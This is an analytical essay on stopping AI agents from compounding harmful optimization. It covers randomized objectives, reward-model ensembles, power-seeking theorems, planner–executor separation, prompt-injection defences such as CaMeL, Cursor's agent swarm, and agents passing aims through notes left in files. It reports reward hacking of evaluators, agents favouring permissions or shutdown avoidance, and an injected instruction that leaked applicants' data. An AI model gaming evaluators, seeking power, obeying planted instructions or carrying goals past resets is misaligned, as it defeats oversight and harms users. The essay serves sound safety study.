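Suppose one option raises speed by 10 points and readability by 0, while another raises both by 4. With equal weights, the agent always takes the lopsided option, because it scores 5 against 4. If the developer draws the weight on speed uniformly between 0 and 1 at each step, with the remaining weight on readability, the agent takes the lopsided option only when the weight on speed exceeds 0.4. It does so 60% of the time, and makes ten lopsided choices in a row in about 0.6% of ten-step runs.

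### How often the developer has to redraw

With q = 0.1, a quantilizer makes an action in the top tenth ten times as likely as usual and never takes an action outside it. Let s be the probability that a randomly drawn objective puts a certain harmful action in the top fraction, and let p be the action's ordinary probability. Averaged over the draws, its probability is

s × (p/q) + (1-s) × 0 = (s/q) × p.

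If the developer draws an objective independently for each step, these factors multiply, and a harmful sequence of n steps becomes (s/q)^n times as likely as under ordinary behaviour. With q = 0.1, the factor is 1 at any length if s = 0.1, but about 9.8 million over ten steps if s = 0.5.

Drawing one objective for the whole task helps far less. Suppose that any objective that favours one of the ten harmful steps favours all of them. With s = 0.1, one task in ten gets such an objective, and in that task the course becomes ten billion times as likely as usual. The average factor is then a billion. For a redraw every m steps, it is s^(n/m) / q^n:

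| Redraw, over ten steps with q = 0.1 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1 | 9.8 million |
| Every 2 steps | 100,000 | 310 million |
| Every 5 steps | 100 million | 2.5 billion |
| Never | 1 billion | 5 billion |

To keep the factor at 1, s must be no larger than q^m. That limit is one in ten if the developer redraws the objective at every step, but one in 100,000 if the developer redraws it every five steps. If every objective in the pool is equally likely to be drawn and at least one favours the harmful steps, s is at least one divided by the size of the pool. Redrawing every five steps would therefore require at least 100,000 objectives, so in practice the developer has to redraw at every step. The agent may also need a fresh context at each redraw, since some models in the tests by Menon and colleagues kept pursuing an old goal after their instructions changed.

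The same arithmetic applies to useful actions. Whatever the objective, a quantilizer keeps actions with a total ordinary probability of q. If the goals are so unrelated that every action has the same chance of reaching the top fraction, that chance is exactly q, and s/q is 1 for useful and harmful actions alike. Averaged over the draws, the agent then behaves as it would without any objective. Optimizing at each step achieves nothing overall, and the developer could get the same result more simply by having the agent imitate ordinary behaviour.

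To be worthwhile, a pool of objectives has to favour useful steps much more often than harmful ones. A pool of several proxies for the same goal might do this. Suppose nine proxies in ten rank each useful step in the top tenth, and only one in ten ranks each harmful step there. A useful ten-step course then becomes about 3.5 billion times as likely as usual, while a harmful one becomes no more likely.

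### The best case for several proxies

An agent might move one metre towards the intended goal at each step and also drift about two metres sideways because of the error in its proxy. With a single proxy, the drift is always in the same direction, so after 400 steps the agent is 400 metres ahead and 800 metres off course. If every step uses a new proxy with an independent error, progress still grows in proportion to the number of steps, but drift grows only with the square root of that number. After 400 steps, the agent is still 400 metres ahead but typically only 40 metres off course.

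Real developers have only a few proxies, so the same errors keep coming back. Let J be the number of proxies, ρ the correlation between their errors and σ the typical error per step. If the developer picks one of the J at random each time, the typical error after n steps is

σ √( n + n(n-1) v ), where v = 1/J + (J-1)ρ/J.

| Proxies | Correlation of errors | Metres off course after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
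| 1 | – | 800 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 620 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 569 |
| 5 | 0 | 360 |
| 100 | 0 | 89 |
| A new one every step | 0 | 40 |

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses the same v to describe the error that remains after averaging the scores of J evaluators. The effective number of independent evaluators is 1/v. At a correlation of 0.5, five evaluators are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to only about two.

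In this model, picking one proxy per step leaves about as much error over a long task as averaging all of them at every step. The two methods differ when only some of the proxies overrate an action. Suppose one proxy in five gives an exploit 100 points and the others give it 0, while all five give an honest action 10 points. The exploit averages 20 points, so an agent that uses the average takes it at every step, while an agent that follows one randomly chosen proxy takes it at one step in five on average. If the faulty proxy gives the exploit 40 points instead, the exploit averages 8 and the first agent never takes it, but the second still takes it at one step in five. Random choice is therefore riskier if a single bad step can do serious damage.

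### What ensembles of reward models show

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which learns how to score answers from human comparisons. An ensemble combines several reward models, usually by averaging their scores. Experiments with ensembles therefore give some idea of what choosing randomly among proxies could achieve.

In early work, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that an ensemble almost always worked better than a single reward model. When the system picked the best of many drafts, combining the scores cautiously, such as by taking the lowest, prevented over-optimization from reducing true quality. Plain averaging did not prevent this when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Under reinforcement learning, even the cautious methods needed a small penalty for straying from the original model.

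In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a more sceptical conclusion. For each task and model size, they fine-tuned five separately pretrained networks five times each, producing 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on ordinary data. But on two of the tasks, when two reward models from different pretrained networks scored the same 16 drafts, their top-scoring drafts differed more than half the time.

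Averaging five reward models took advantage of some of the differences between them. In a Reddit summarization task, summaries picked by a single reward model scored higher than the original model's summaries 85.3% of the time, as measured by a larger reward model. Averaging five reward models that shared a pretrained network raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretrained networks raised it to 90%.

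However, Eisenstein and colleagues also found flaws that ensembles did not remove. An assistant trained to be helpful began writing about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons had that format. Three of the five reward models had the same effect when used alone, so a random draw would have picked one of them 60% of the time. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. Training probably led to answers on which all the reward models make the same mistakes.

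More recently, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same problem with evaluators from four developers. A small Qwen model was trained to solve school mathematics problems, and its reward was the average confidence of four models, including the Qwen model itself, that its solution was correct. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising, because the model had found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted even when the answer was wrong.

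Theory supports both the early optimism and the later caution. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy is close enough to the true reward on average, the gains from training on it carry over to the true reward. It also derives how quickly an average of reward models converges as the ensemble grows. But Afrin and Shihab prove that evaluators' scores cannot reveal an error that all of them share. If every evaluator overrates a bad answer by the same amount, its scores are identical to those of a better answer rated accurately. Low disagreement between proxies is therefore no evidence that they are right, and a developer cannot measure ρ without an outside check on quality.

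*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* also tested an evaluator that had the true answer in a fraction of cases. Accuracy stayed stable throughout a long training run when that fraction was 10%, and declined only slightly when it was 1%. This setup is close to switching between two proxies from step to step, with one of them based on the true answers. However, the model was its own evaluator, and the true answers may have improved its judgement of the remaining cases. A separate evaluator that does not learn might benefit less.

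Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in the outside check looks exactly like an error that all the evaluators share. They recommend using two checks whose errors are independent, such as a program that verifies answers exactly and an evaluator that wasn't used in training.

### Means that serve almost any goal

Even if the proxies' errors are independent, very different objectives may favour the same means, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown (the instrumental convergence thesis).

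*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this for agents that act optimally in a world with finitely many, fully visible states. Suppose action A leads to a region with a copy of every option the agent would have after action B, differing only in the names of the states, and perhaps other options too. Suppose also that the agent can reach each region only through that action. Take any assignment of rewards to states and shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way. At least as many of the shuffled versions favour A over B as favour B over A.

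This holds however much the agent values the future. For agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future, a related theorem implies that most shufflings favour avoiding shutdown, because a shut-down agent cannot reach any other state.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* illustrates the counting with Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Four of the six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes make going right the best choice. An agent that ignores the values and picks an outcome at random also survives two times in three, so adding randomness to the agent's choices does not remove the tendency to survive.

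Going right has s = 2/3 for an agent whose goals come from such a shuffle. With a thousand possible outcomes on the right, s would be 99.9%. Suppose gaining one more permission helps with 90% of the objectives in a developer's pool, enough to put it in the top tenth for each of them. Over ten steps, a series of such requests becomes about 3.5 billion times as likely as usual, even though the developer redraws the objective at every step.

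The theorems do not show that agents would take resources away from people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture this, for agents that value the future almost as much as the present. Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that keeping one's options open is very different from disempowering humanity, which could even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

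Thorstad also questions whether counting states is a good guide to behaviour. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most shufflings favour going there. Either this gives developers an easy way to keep agents harmless, or a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike. If the agent would see this, the number of states a choice leads to is a poor guide to what it will do.

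His third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, and what it would do with shuffled values is little evidence of how it will behave. I think this objection is weaker when a developer draws objectives at random, because the agent then acts on many different values. But the developer chooses the pool of objectives and does not have to include every possible shuffling. The important number is how many objectives in that pool favour gaining a permission, which the developer can estimate and can lower by subtracting points for new permissions under every objective.

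### Goals that end with the step

Agents have less reason to gather resources if each objective covers only the current step. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that cares only about the next state, in a world where the rewards of different states are drawn independently from the same distribution. Going left and going right are then equally likely to be best, however many options each direction leads to later. In the Pac-Man example, the agent would compare only the next square on each side, so the probability that going right is best would fall from 2/3 to 1/2.

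Shorter steps give better protection, because a permission gained early in a long step can still help the agent before the step ends. Similarly, a coding agent that resets every hour can benefit from a permission it gains early in the hour.

If the agent does care about later steps, random objectives make the problem worse. An agent that must act before learning its next objective does best by moving to a state from which it can do well on whatever objective comes up. Turner and colleagues define a state's power in much the same way, as the best reward the agent can obtain from that state, averaged over many possible reward functions.

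For example, suppose each option's reward is an independent draw, spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent that picks its best option gets an average of 0.5 with one option, 0.67 with two and 0.9 with nine. A far-sighted agent that expects unknown objectives therefore has a reason to collect options. Redrawing the objective at each step is safer for an agent that values only the current step, but Krueger and colleagues found that training meant to produce such agents can fail.

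### Aiming for enough

Randomness can also make an agent milder without changing its goal. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent with no score to maximize. Its user specifies an aspiration, a set of acceptable totals on one or more measures, such as buying ten oranges or apples in any mix for at most one euro each. The agent must bring the expected totals into this set, but it can choose how.

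At each step, the agent picks one candidate action freely, possibly at random. It adds other candidates that can pull the expected total back towards the target, then draws one action from the whole group. Suppose the target is 10 units, the free choice would lead to a total of 14, and a counteracting action would lead to 8. The agent takes the free choice with probability 1/3, because 1/3 × 14 + 2/3 × 8 = 10. Its target for the next step is then 14 or 8, depending on which action it took.

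This design deliberately keeps the steps consistent by passing a target from one to the next, which preserves the common goal that redrawing would remove. The protection comes from limiting that target. A quantilizer prefers higher scores at every step, whereas an agent with an aspiration has no reason to push a total higher once it expects to end up in the acceptable range. If the grid agent's aspiration allowed a few outages a month, the agent would have no reason to keep loosening the safety thresholds after reaching that level.

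Dima and colleagues argue that choosing randomly among adequate actions is itself a safety measure, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. That argument fails if harmful ways of reaching the target are common. A modest target can also lead an agent to take extreme actions, for instance if the surest way to complete an order is to lock out everyone who could cancel it.

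They therefore suggest using the agent's freedom of choice to apply further safety criteria. The agent could stay close to a default behavior, or avoid situations where a malfunction could severely disrupt its surroundings. The criteria would only make some actions more likely than others, because maximizing a safety criterion could also have unintended consequences.

The proof that the agent meets any achievable aspiration requires an accurate model of a finite world in which no state recurs, and it covers only the expected total. An agent that delivers nothing half the time and 20 units the other half still meets a target of 10, so Dima and colleagues suggest that the agent should also prefer actions that make the total less variable.

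## Separating the planner from the executor

Even with a redrawn objective, one agent still decides what to do and then does it. The fifth measure assigns these jobs to separate systems. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes four tasks. Several AI models compete to propose and criticize plans. People choose a plan, with advice from other models that look for problems. Specialized agents each carry out a bounded part of the plan, within a set budget and schedule. Other systems monitor the work and report to people, who can have the plan changed. The planner has information about the whole task but cannot carry it out, and each executor has information only about its own part.

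### One plan from proposal to execution

Suppose a power company uses this design to reduce outages on its grid:

| Part | What it sees | What it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Planners | The request, past outages and a copy of the grid software | Their own proposals |
| Critics | The proposals and the same records | Their own reports |
| Engineer in charge | The proposals and the critics' reports | The choice of plan, its budget and its limits |
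| Executors | One work order and the files it concerns | Those files |
| Monitors | Test results, spending and the state of the grid | Their reports to the engineer |

One planner proposes new sensor software for 20 substations and looser safety thresholds for 40 others. A critic objects that the looser thresholds would improve the outage figures but make a catastrophic blackout more likely. The engineer deletes the threshold change and approves the rest. An executor then receives an order to replace the software at one substation and has no access to the threshold settings. If the new software fails its tests, the executor reports the failure instead of looking for another way to reduce outages. The planner may propose a revision, which the critics and the engineer assess in the same way.

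### Services without a lasting goal

Drexler developed the idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) under the name comprehensive AI services. He argues that even superhuman AI could consist of many services, each with a bounded task, instead of one agent with its own goals. He has since called such arrangements open agencies.

Drexler's main example is engineering design. One system discusses with the client what to build, and another turns the answers into technical specifications. A third generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them. He points out that none of these components has the task of optimizing "a utility function over states of the world". Developers select each component for how well it does its own job. Any other behavior wastes time and computing power, so selection should work against it.

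That argument depends on what developers select for. If they judge planners by how whole projects turn out months later, they favour planners whose early plans make later ones succeed. Krueger and colleagues observed this effect of selection even in short-sighted learners.

Drexler also explains how to score a planner without rewarding it for manipulating the client. A planner that maximizes actual results maximizes the probability that the client accepts a plan times the plan's value if carried out, so it gains by hiding risks. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if carried out and the client accepts an honest description of it half the time, for an expected result of 5. A misleading description that raises acceptance to 90% raises the expected result to 9. If the developer scores the plan only on its value once accepted, both descriptions score 10 and the planner gains nothing by misleading the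 client. Drexler warns that competition may restore the incentive to mislead, because customers may prefer the advisers whose plans sound best.

Drexler expects people to keep the final choice in strategic matters, where quality matters more than speed. A system that could make an excellent decision could also offer a set of excellent options, and people can approve swift responses to foreseeable events in advance. The case for leaving the choice to people is weaker in fast conflicts, where an agent that acts without waiting for approval can respond sooner. Drexler expects speed to favour direct AI control in missile defence and financial trading.

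### The plan as a shared objective

Even if no component has a lasting goal, the plan can serve as one. Every executor works from the same plan, so their steps are more consistent than they would be without it. On this view, separating the planner from the executor concentrates the optimization in one document without reducing it.

Experiments suggest that executors follow a plan's priorities closely. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave agents tasks with two useful pieces of information that could be looked up in either order. Each pair of plans differed only in which piece to look up first. Across 160 tasks and two models, switching that priority changed how often the agents looked up a given piece first by 67 to 99 percentage points. In one group of retail tasks, a model looked up the same piece first in 91% of runs under one plan and 0.3% under the other.

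In a follow-up test, the record that agents without a plan started with depended heavily on the order in which a customer's account records were listed. Reversing that order changed how often they began with a given record by 63 to 98 percentage points. Agents with a plan followed its priority almost every time in either order, so a shared plan had replaced an arbitrary influence on their choice. The plan's effect on whether agents completed their tasks was much less clear.

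*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for agents that operate desktop programs. A planner wrote complete instructions before the executor saw the screen. Three executors solved 24%, 29% and 38% of tasks when they worked alone. Under this design, they solved 65%, 67% and 68% of a smaller set of tasks, with up to five plans per task. The choice of planner made more difference than the choice of executor. On 17 tasks, the best of nine planners succeeded 12 times and the second best 10 times.

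In the random walk, suppose each of 400 executors takes one step, with a 95% chance of following the plan's direction. The walk ends about 360 metres from the start, compared with 20 metres for independent steps.

But doing all the optimization in the planner can also restore part of the quantilizer's guarantee. If the planner picks once from the top tenth of complete plans, and the executors add no optimization of their own, any harmful plan is at most ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If ten executors each pick from the better half of their options, that limit rises to 10 × 2^10, or 10,240 times. A planner that builds its plan through many rounds of optimization can exceed the tenfold limit before any executor starts.

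### Reading the plan before anything happens

The usual reply to the objection is that people can read a plan and reject it before it takes effect. If reviewers reject nine harmful plans in ten, the ceiling in the quantilizer example falls from ten to one. A complete plan also shows how its steps combine. An engineer who sees 40 loosened thresholds in one list can spot a pattern that someone approving one change at a time would probably miss.

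How much this helps depends on whether people can follow the plan. Foerster and colleagues list being able to inspect and approve a plan as one benefit of their design. But their plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, because the planner had to prepare for screens it could not see. If each branch had two independent outcomes, 40 branches would allow about a trillion paths. Plans for simpler office tasks averaged 52 lines and four branches. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), warns that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions.

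A shorter plan is easier to read but leaves more for the executors to decide. An order to "cut false alarms at this substation" gives the executor its own proxy goal, which it could meet by loosening the alarm threshold. Ordinary requests often leave such gaps. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts 60 test tasks by how much their instructions leave open and classes only 18 as fully specified.

Some gaps in a plan appear only when the work begins, so planners need to revise. Drexler says that sensible plans always include plans for their own revision. But each revision lets the results of earlier steps shape later ones. If one planner receives every report and keeps issuing new orders, it starts to resemble a single long-running agent that acts through its executors. The company could start a fresh planner for each revision, but the new planner would still read the old plan and its results.

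Reviewers may also be unable to judge a plan's distant effects. An engineer can check whether a work order touches the thresholds, but can't easily predict what a new maintenance policy will do to the grid in ten years. Competition between planners can make this worse. If one proposal in a hundred is harmful but looks better than any honest one, a reviewer who picks the most convincing of 20 proposals will choose a harmful one about 18% of the time. Drexler suggests that AI critics and models of what people would disapprove of can help, but acknowledges that even effective human oversight is not enough to prevent enormous problems.

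Critics help less if one model fills every role, because a fresh copy of the planner will probably miss what the planner missed. Using different models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since leading models often make the same errors.

### Plans that outsiders cannot change

Computer security researchers use a stricter version of this design against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a pattern called plan-then-execute. An agent asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss first commits to reading the calendar and then writing to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can corrupt the text of the email but cannot add another action or change the recipient. With this restriction, the agent can no longer take on arbitrary tasks. *Architecting Resilient LLM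 Agents* (2025) describes a version that also checks the plan against fixed security rules before execution begins.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) develops the idea further. A privileged model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program for the task. A quarantined model reads untrusted material but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. The untrusted material can determine which branch of the program runs, but cannot add a new one.

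That protection can fail when one agent instructs another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction hidden in the database passed into the summary, which the coordinating agent included in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

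Peters-Gill and colleagues solved this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when each agent used it independently, and never with separate channels.

Fixing the plan in advance costs a good deal of useful work. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss on industrial maintenance tasks, and Foerster and colleagues measured it on desktop tasks. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, tested CaMeL on shopping, programming and everyday tasks that require an agent to replan as it goes:

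| Tasks | Result when the agent fixes its plan in advance |
|---|---|
| Industrial maintenance | Success fell by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models |
| Desktop programs | A large model kept at most 57% of its usual performance, even with five attempts per task |
| Tasks that require replanning | None completed, compared with 52% to 60% for three of the four models without CaMeL |

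*AutoDojo* notes that CaMeL needs extensive rules written specifically for the replanning tasks, so its score of zero may partly reflect the lack of those rules. But the older test on which CaMeL did well was unusually favorable to it, since only 6 of the 97 tasks require replanning.

Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues saw occurred because the need for another action became clear only after the agent had read some data. In some other failures, an executor that could not find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for similar ones, and the fixed program continued without detecting the substitution. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) reports that letting the planner replan during a task recovers almost all of the lost performance. However, replanning also restores a way for earlier results to influence later steps.

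These designs stop outsiders from adding actions to a plan, but outsiders can still redirect an agent by exploiting the plan's existing branches. Foerster and colleagues sent agents to an attacker's website by hiding a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the extra checks they tried did not reliably prevent it. Compounding can also happen without an outsider, since a plan to loosen every threshold on the grid would pass CaMeL's test if the company itself had requested it, and the software would carry it out. Protection from outside instructions can even increase consistency across steps, because it removes influences that would have changed some of them, such as a warning in a file that the thresholds are already too loose.

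A fixed plan limits compounding in one respect, because its executors cannot add steps to exploit an opportunity that an earlier step created. The limit lasts only until the next plan, which starts from the conditions the previous plan left.

### How Cursor kept agents on one goal

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, separated planners from workers for almost the opposite reason. It wanted agents to pursue one large goal for weeks. Its best-known experiment was an attempt to build a web browser from scratch, which Wilson Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. A fuller account, Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, explains how the team arrived at the final design:

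| Design | What happened |
|---|---|
| Equal agents that claim tasks in a shared file | Twenty agents did about as much work as one to three |
| A planner, a lead executor with workers, and a judge | Coordination improved, but the slowest worker delayed everyone and the plan adapted poorly |
| One lead executor that also plans | It paused at random, did the workers' jobs itself and declared success too early |
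| Planners that create sub-planners, with separate workers | The system ran for a week without human help |

In the first design, agents had to lock the shared file before editing it. They often held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Removing the locks reduced the delays but didn't fix the deeper problem that no agent took responsibility for hard tasks. The agents chose small, safe changes, and the project went long periods without progress. Low consistency between their steps had much the same effect as in the random walk, where many steps cover little distance.

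The judge in the second design decided after each cycle whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Cursor later dropped both the judge and the separate planner. This left a single executor with more jobs than it could handle, which led to the final design.

In that design, a root planner is responsible for the user's entire request and writes no code. It can hand parts of the request to sub-planners, which can divide them further. Each worker receives one task and its own copy of the code, has no information about the larger system and does not communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it reports its changes, findings and concerns to the planner. The workers therefore need no lasting goal, as Drexler proposed. The root planner does keep one, and it adjusts its instructions as reports come in, without a person approving each plan.

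The system wrote over a million lines of code and peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reports that the company wanted to know whether agents could work for days without drifting from their task. They mostly could, although the browser they built was buggy and incomplete.

Lin reports that even with the roles separated, the system still needed periodic fresh starts to prevent drift and tunnel vision. To keep the agents on course, the team also made them discard earlier material by rewriting their notes instead of adding to them and by summarizing their context when it filled up. The agents also reread reminders of their goal.

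The arrangement also amplified mistakes in the original request. Lin concludes that agents "will follow instructions to the end, good or bad." Agents given a vague instruction to implement web standards went deep into obscure features. An early version of the browser had a structure that could not be extended into a full browser, which Lin blames on the initial specification.

In July 2026, Cursor tested an improved system by having it rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. Cursor uses the strongest models as planners and generally cheaper ones as workers. Every combination of models eventually passed all the tests, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. The job cost $5,153 with Claude Opus 4.8 in both roles and $1,339 with Opus as planner and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 as worker. Planning accounted for two-thirds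 of the lower cost.

With planning divided among many agents, two planners would sometimes build the same thing in incompatible ways, so Cursor had the agents record their decisions in shared design documents and link the code to those documents. It also tested a short field guide that the agents maintained and every new agent received at startup.

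## Rebuilding consistency through notes left in the environment

Cursor deliberately set up its agents' shared design documents, but an agent can use almost any file to pass information to later steps. None of the five measures removes the traces that earlier steps leave in the environment. If later steps can recover an aim from those traces, they may pursue it again even after the developer has cleared the context, limited the memory or changed the model.

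### Remembering by changing the surroundings

An agent with no internal memory chooses each action from what it observes at that moment. Its earlier actions can still influence that choice if they changed something it now observes. People do this when they leave a book by the front door so they remember to take it to work.

Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999), in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, tested whether a program could learn by trial and error to leave itself notes in its environment. In one example, a cart drives right along a track to a loading point, then returns to the start to unload. The stretch in between looks the same in both directions, and the cart cannot detect whether it is carrying a load, so without memory it cannot tell which way to go. A single external bit, which the cart can set, clear and observe, solves the problem. The cart sets the bit at the unloading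 point and drives right while it is set, then clears it at the loading point and drives left while it is clear.

The learners had one such bit and two extra actions, to set it and to clear it. They received rewards for finishing the task but none for using the bit sensibly. On a small maze and a short track, both learning methods usually found the best solution. On a track with five locations, most runs found the shortest possible trip, which took nine steps, although a few later lost it. When Peshkin and colleagues added a second loading point that earned a penalty, only one of the two methods came close to the best solution.

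With enough bits of external memory, a memoryless agent can in principle do as well as one that remembers everything relevant, but learning to use those bits is harder. In *The act of remembering* (2020), two standard methods failed to make consistent use of a one-bit memory in a small test world where gravity could be on or off. One difficulty was that the agent could flip the bit at any time, regardless of what had happened, and so mislead itself about its situation. A language model has an advantage because it can already read and write sentences, so it doesn't have to discover what a note means by trial and error.

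### Trails that nobody wrote as messages

Some insects coordinate this way. Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term stigmergy in 1959 to explain how termites coordinate so well. In his account, the result of one piece of work prompts the next. Ants find food by following chemical trails left by other ants. No insect has to remember the whole route or instruct another.

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how ordinary surroundings can serve as memory, without any bits set aside for that purpose. It defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made a different observation earlier. For example, a reader named Alice folds the corner of a page to mark her place. In the paper's model, she sees a folded page only after having seen an unfolded one, so she can infer from the fold that she saw the page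 unfolded, even if she has forgotten it.

Their Artifact Reduction Theorem concerns a history H, which is the sequence of everything the agent has observed and done. If H contains at least two observations and at least one of them is an artifact, there is a shorter history H′, with one observation fewer, such that

I(O; H) = I(O; H′).

Here O is the agent's next observation and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The shorter history predicts O exactly as well as the full history does. Alice can forget the unfolded page because the folded one implies it. The agent can shorten its history further if several artifacts point to different earlier observations.

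The theorem requires certainty. If a friend might have folded the page before Alice opened the book, the fold doesn't guarantee anything about what she saw, so it is no longer an artifact. Most notes that an AI agent finds in a project are similarly uncertain, since somebody else may have written them or they may be wrong. Martin and colleagues leave open what can be proved about traces that give only partial information.

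Martin and colleagues ran experiments with a simulated agent that had to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. Each cell showed a faint pattern of noise, and the agent could see only the cells around it. It earned a reward for reaching the goal and nothing for any other move. They varied the number of adjustable weights the agent had for each action, and ran every size of agent on grids with and without a visible path.

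A simple linear learner that could see the shortest path collected more reward with 16 weights per action than one with 64 weights and no path. Without a path, linear learners with fewer than 256 weights could not reach the goal. Other marks also helped agents of some sizes. An agent with 256 weights that could see a randomly drawn path matched an agent with 400 weights on an empty grid, so the benefit did not come only from following a line to the goal.

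In the last experiment, the agent left its own trail, a slowly fading mark in each cell it visited. It got no reward for leaving or following these marks. The trail increased total reward at nearly every agent size. At 256 weights, the agent did at least as well as a larger agent without a trail, the only statistically significant result of this kind. The experiment covered only linear learners because the neural networks couldn't learn a good strategy while the grid kept changing.

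The marks appeared automatically wherever the agent went, so the agent never chose to write anything. Martin and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether agents would deliberately leave traces for later use. An agent working on a codebase also leaves a trail automatically, in its half-finished scripts and changed settings.

### Four conditions for passing on an aim

A later step can take up an earlier step's aim through a trace only if four things happen. The earlier step has to write the trace, the trace has to survive, the later step has to find it, and the later step has to follow it. If w, s, f and a are the probabilities of these four events, each given the ones before it, the aim gets through with probability

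P = w × s × f × a.

With w = 0.2, s = 0.5, f = 0.2 and a = 0.5, for instance, P is 1%.

| Condition | More likely if | Less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Written | The agent keeps working notes or expects a successor | The agent can write to few places |
| Survives | Later steps use the same files and services | The developer wipes the workspace between steps |
| Found | Each step reads the whole project before starting | Each step opens only the files it needs |
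| Followed | The trace looks like an instruction or a useful shortcut | The agent checks whether its own task justifies the action |

When Das and colleagues tested agents without a memory tool, most still wrote the goal to a file, but a later agent found and followed such a note only about one time in seven.

A low probability of success per run gives little protection to a developer who runs many agents. At 1% per run, the chance of at least one success is 39% over 50 independent runs and about 99% over 500. To keep that chance below 10% over 500 runs, the developer must cut the probability per run almost fiftyfold, to about 0.02%. Because the four probabilities multiply, reducing each of them to 38% of its former value is enough.

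Real runs are seldom independent, which can make the risk smaller or larger. The 1% might be an average over many kinds of task, where one kind in a hundred always produces a note that works and the rest never do. A developer who runs the same task 500 times would then still have only a 1% chance of getting any working note. But a note in a shared folder can reach every later session, so if one session writes a note that works, hundreds of others may have a chance to find it.

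How much wiping helps depends on how often the developer does it. Suppose each session has a 1% chance of leaving a note, and every note stays until the next wipe:

| Sessions between wipes | Sessions that start with a note in place |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 4% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 90% |

An aim can accumulate influence even if only a few steps follow it. In the random walk, suppose one episode in ten follows the direction in the same surviving note and the others each pick a direction at random. The correlation between any two episodes is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. Over 40,000 episodes, this takes the walker about 20 times as far as it would get without the note.

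### Reasons to write for a successor

Let c be the value an agent gives up by writing a note, V the value the agent places on a later step taking up its aim, and p the chance that the note survives and a later step finds and follows it. The agent has a reason to write if pV > c. With the figures above, p is 5%, so V has to be more than 20 times c. If the agent cares only about its own step, V is zero and the note is never worth writing for a successor's sake. But writing a note takes so little effort that even a weak interest in later steps could be enough.

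A short-sighted agent may still write notes for its own use during a long step, and the next instance may find them. If that instance is also short-sighted, it will use only what helps with its own step. These notes therefore pass on shortcuts more readily than distant goals, but shortcuts can be enough for compounding. If the agent that maintains the electricity grid's software leaves a reminder that looser thresholds make the simulation tests pass, every later instance with the same proxy has a reason to follow it.

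An agent with longer aims faces a problem that economists have studied in people. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who makes the best plan today will still want to follow it later. Suppose a person gives full weight to a reward today, half weight to one tomorrow and 40% weight to one the day after. On Monday, this person prefers 15 units of reward on Wednesday to 10 on Tuesday, because 0.4 × 15 is 6 and 0.5 × 10 is 5. On Tuesday, the 10 units count in full and the 15 count as 7.5, so the person takes the 10, although only the date has changed. Strotz showed that a person will keep to the original plan whenever they review it later only if the weight falls by the same factor with each unit of delay.

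People who do not foresee the change keep making plans and abandoning them. Those who foresee it can respond in two ways. One is precommitment, which means removing some of their future options or attaching penalties to them. Strotz, for example, had his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. The other is consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan that their future selves will actually carry out.

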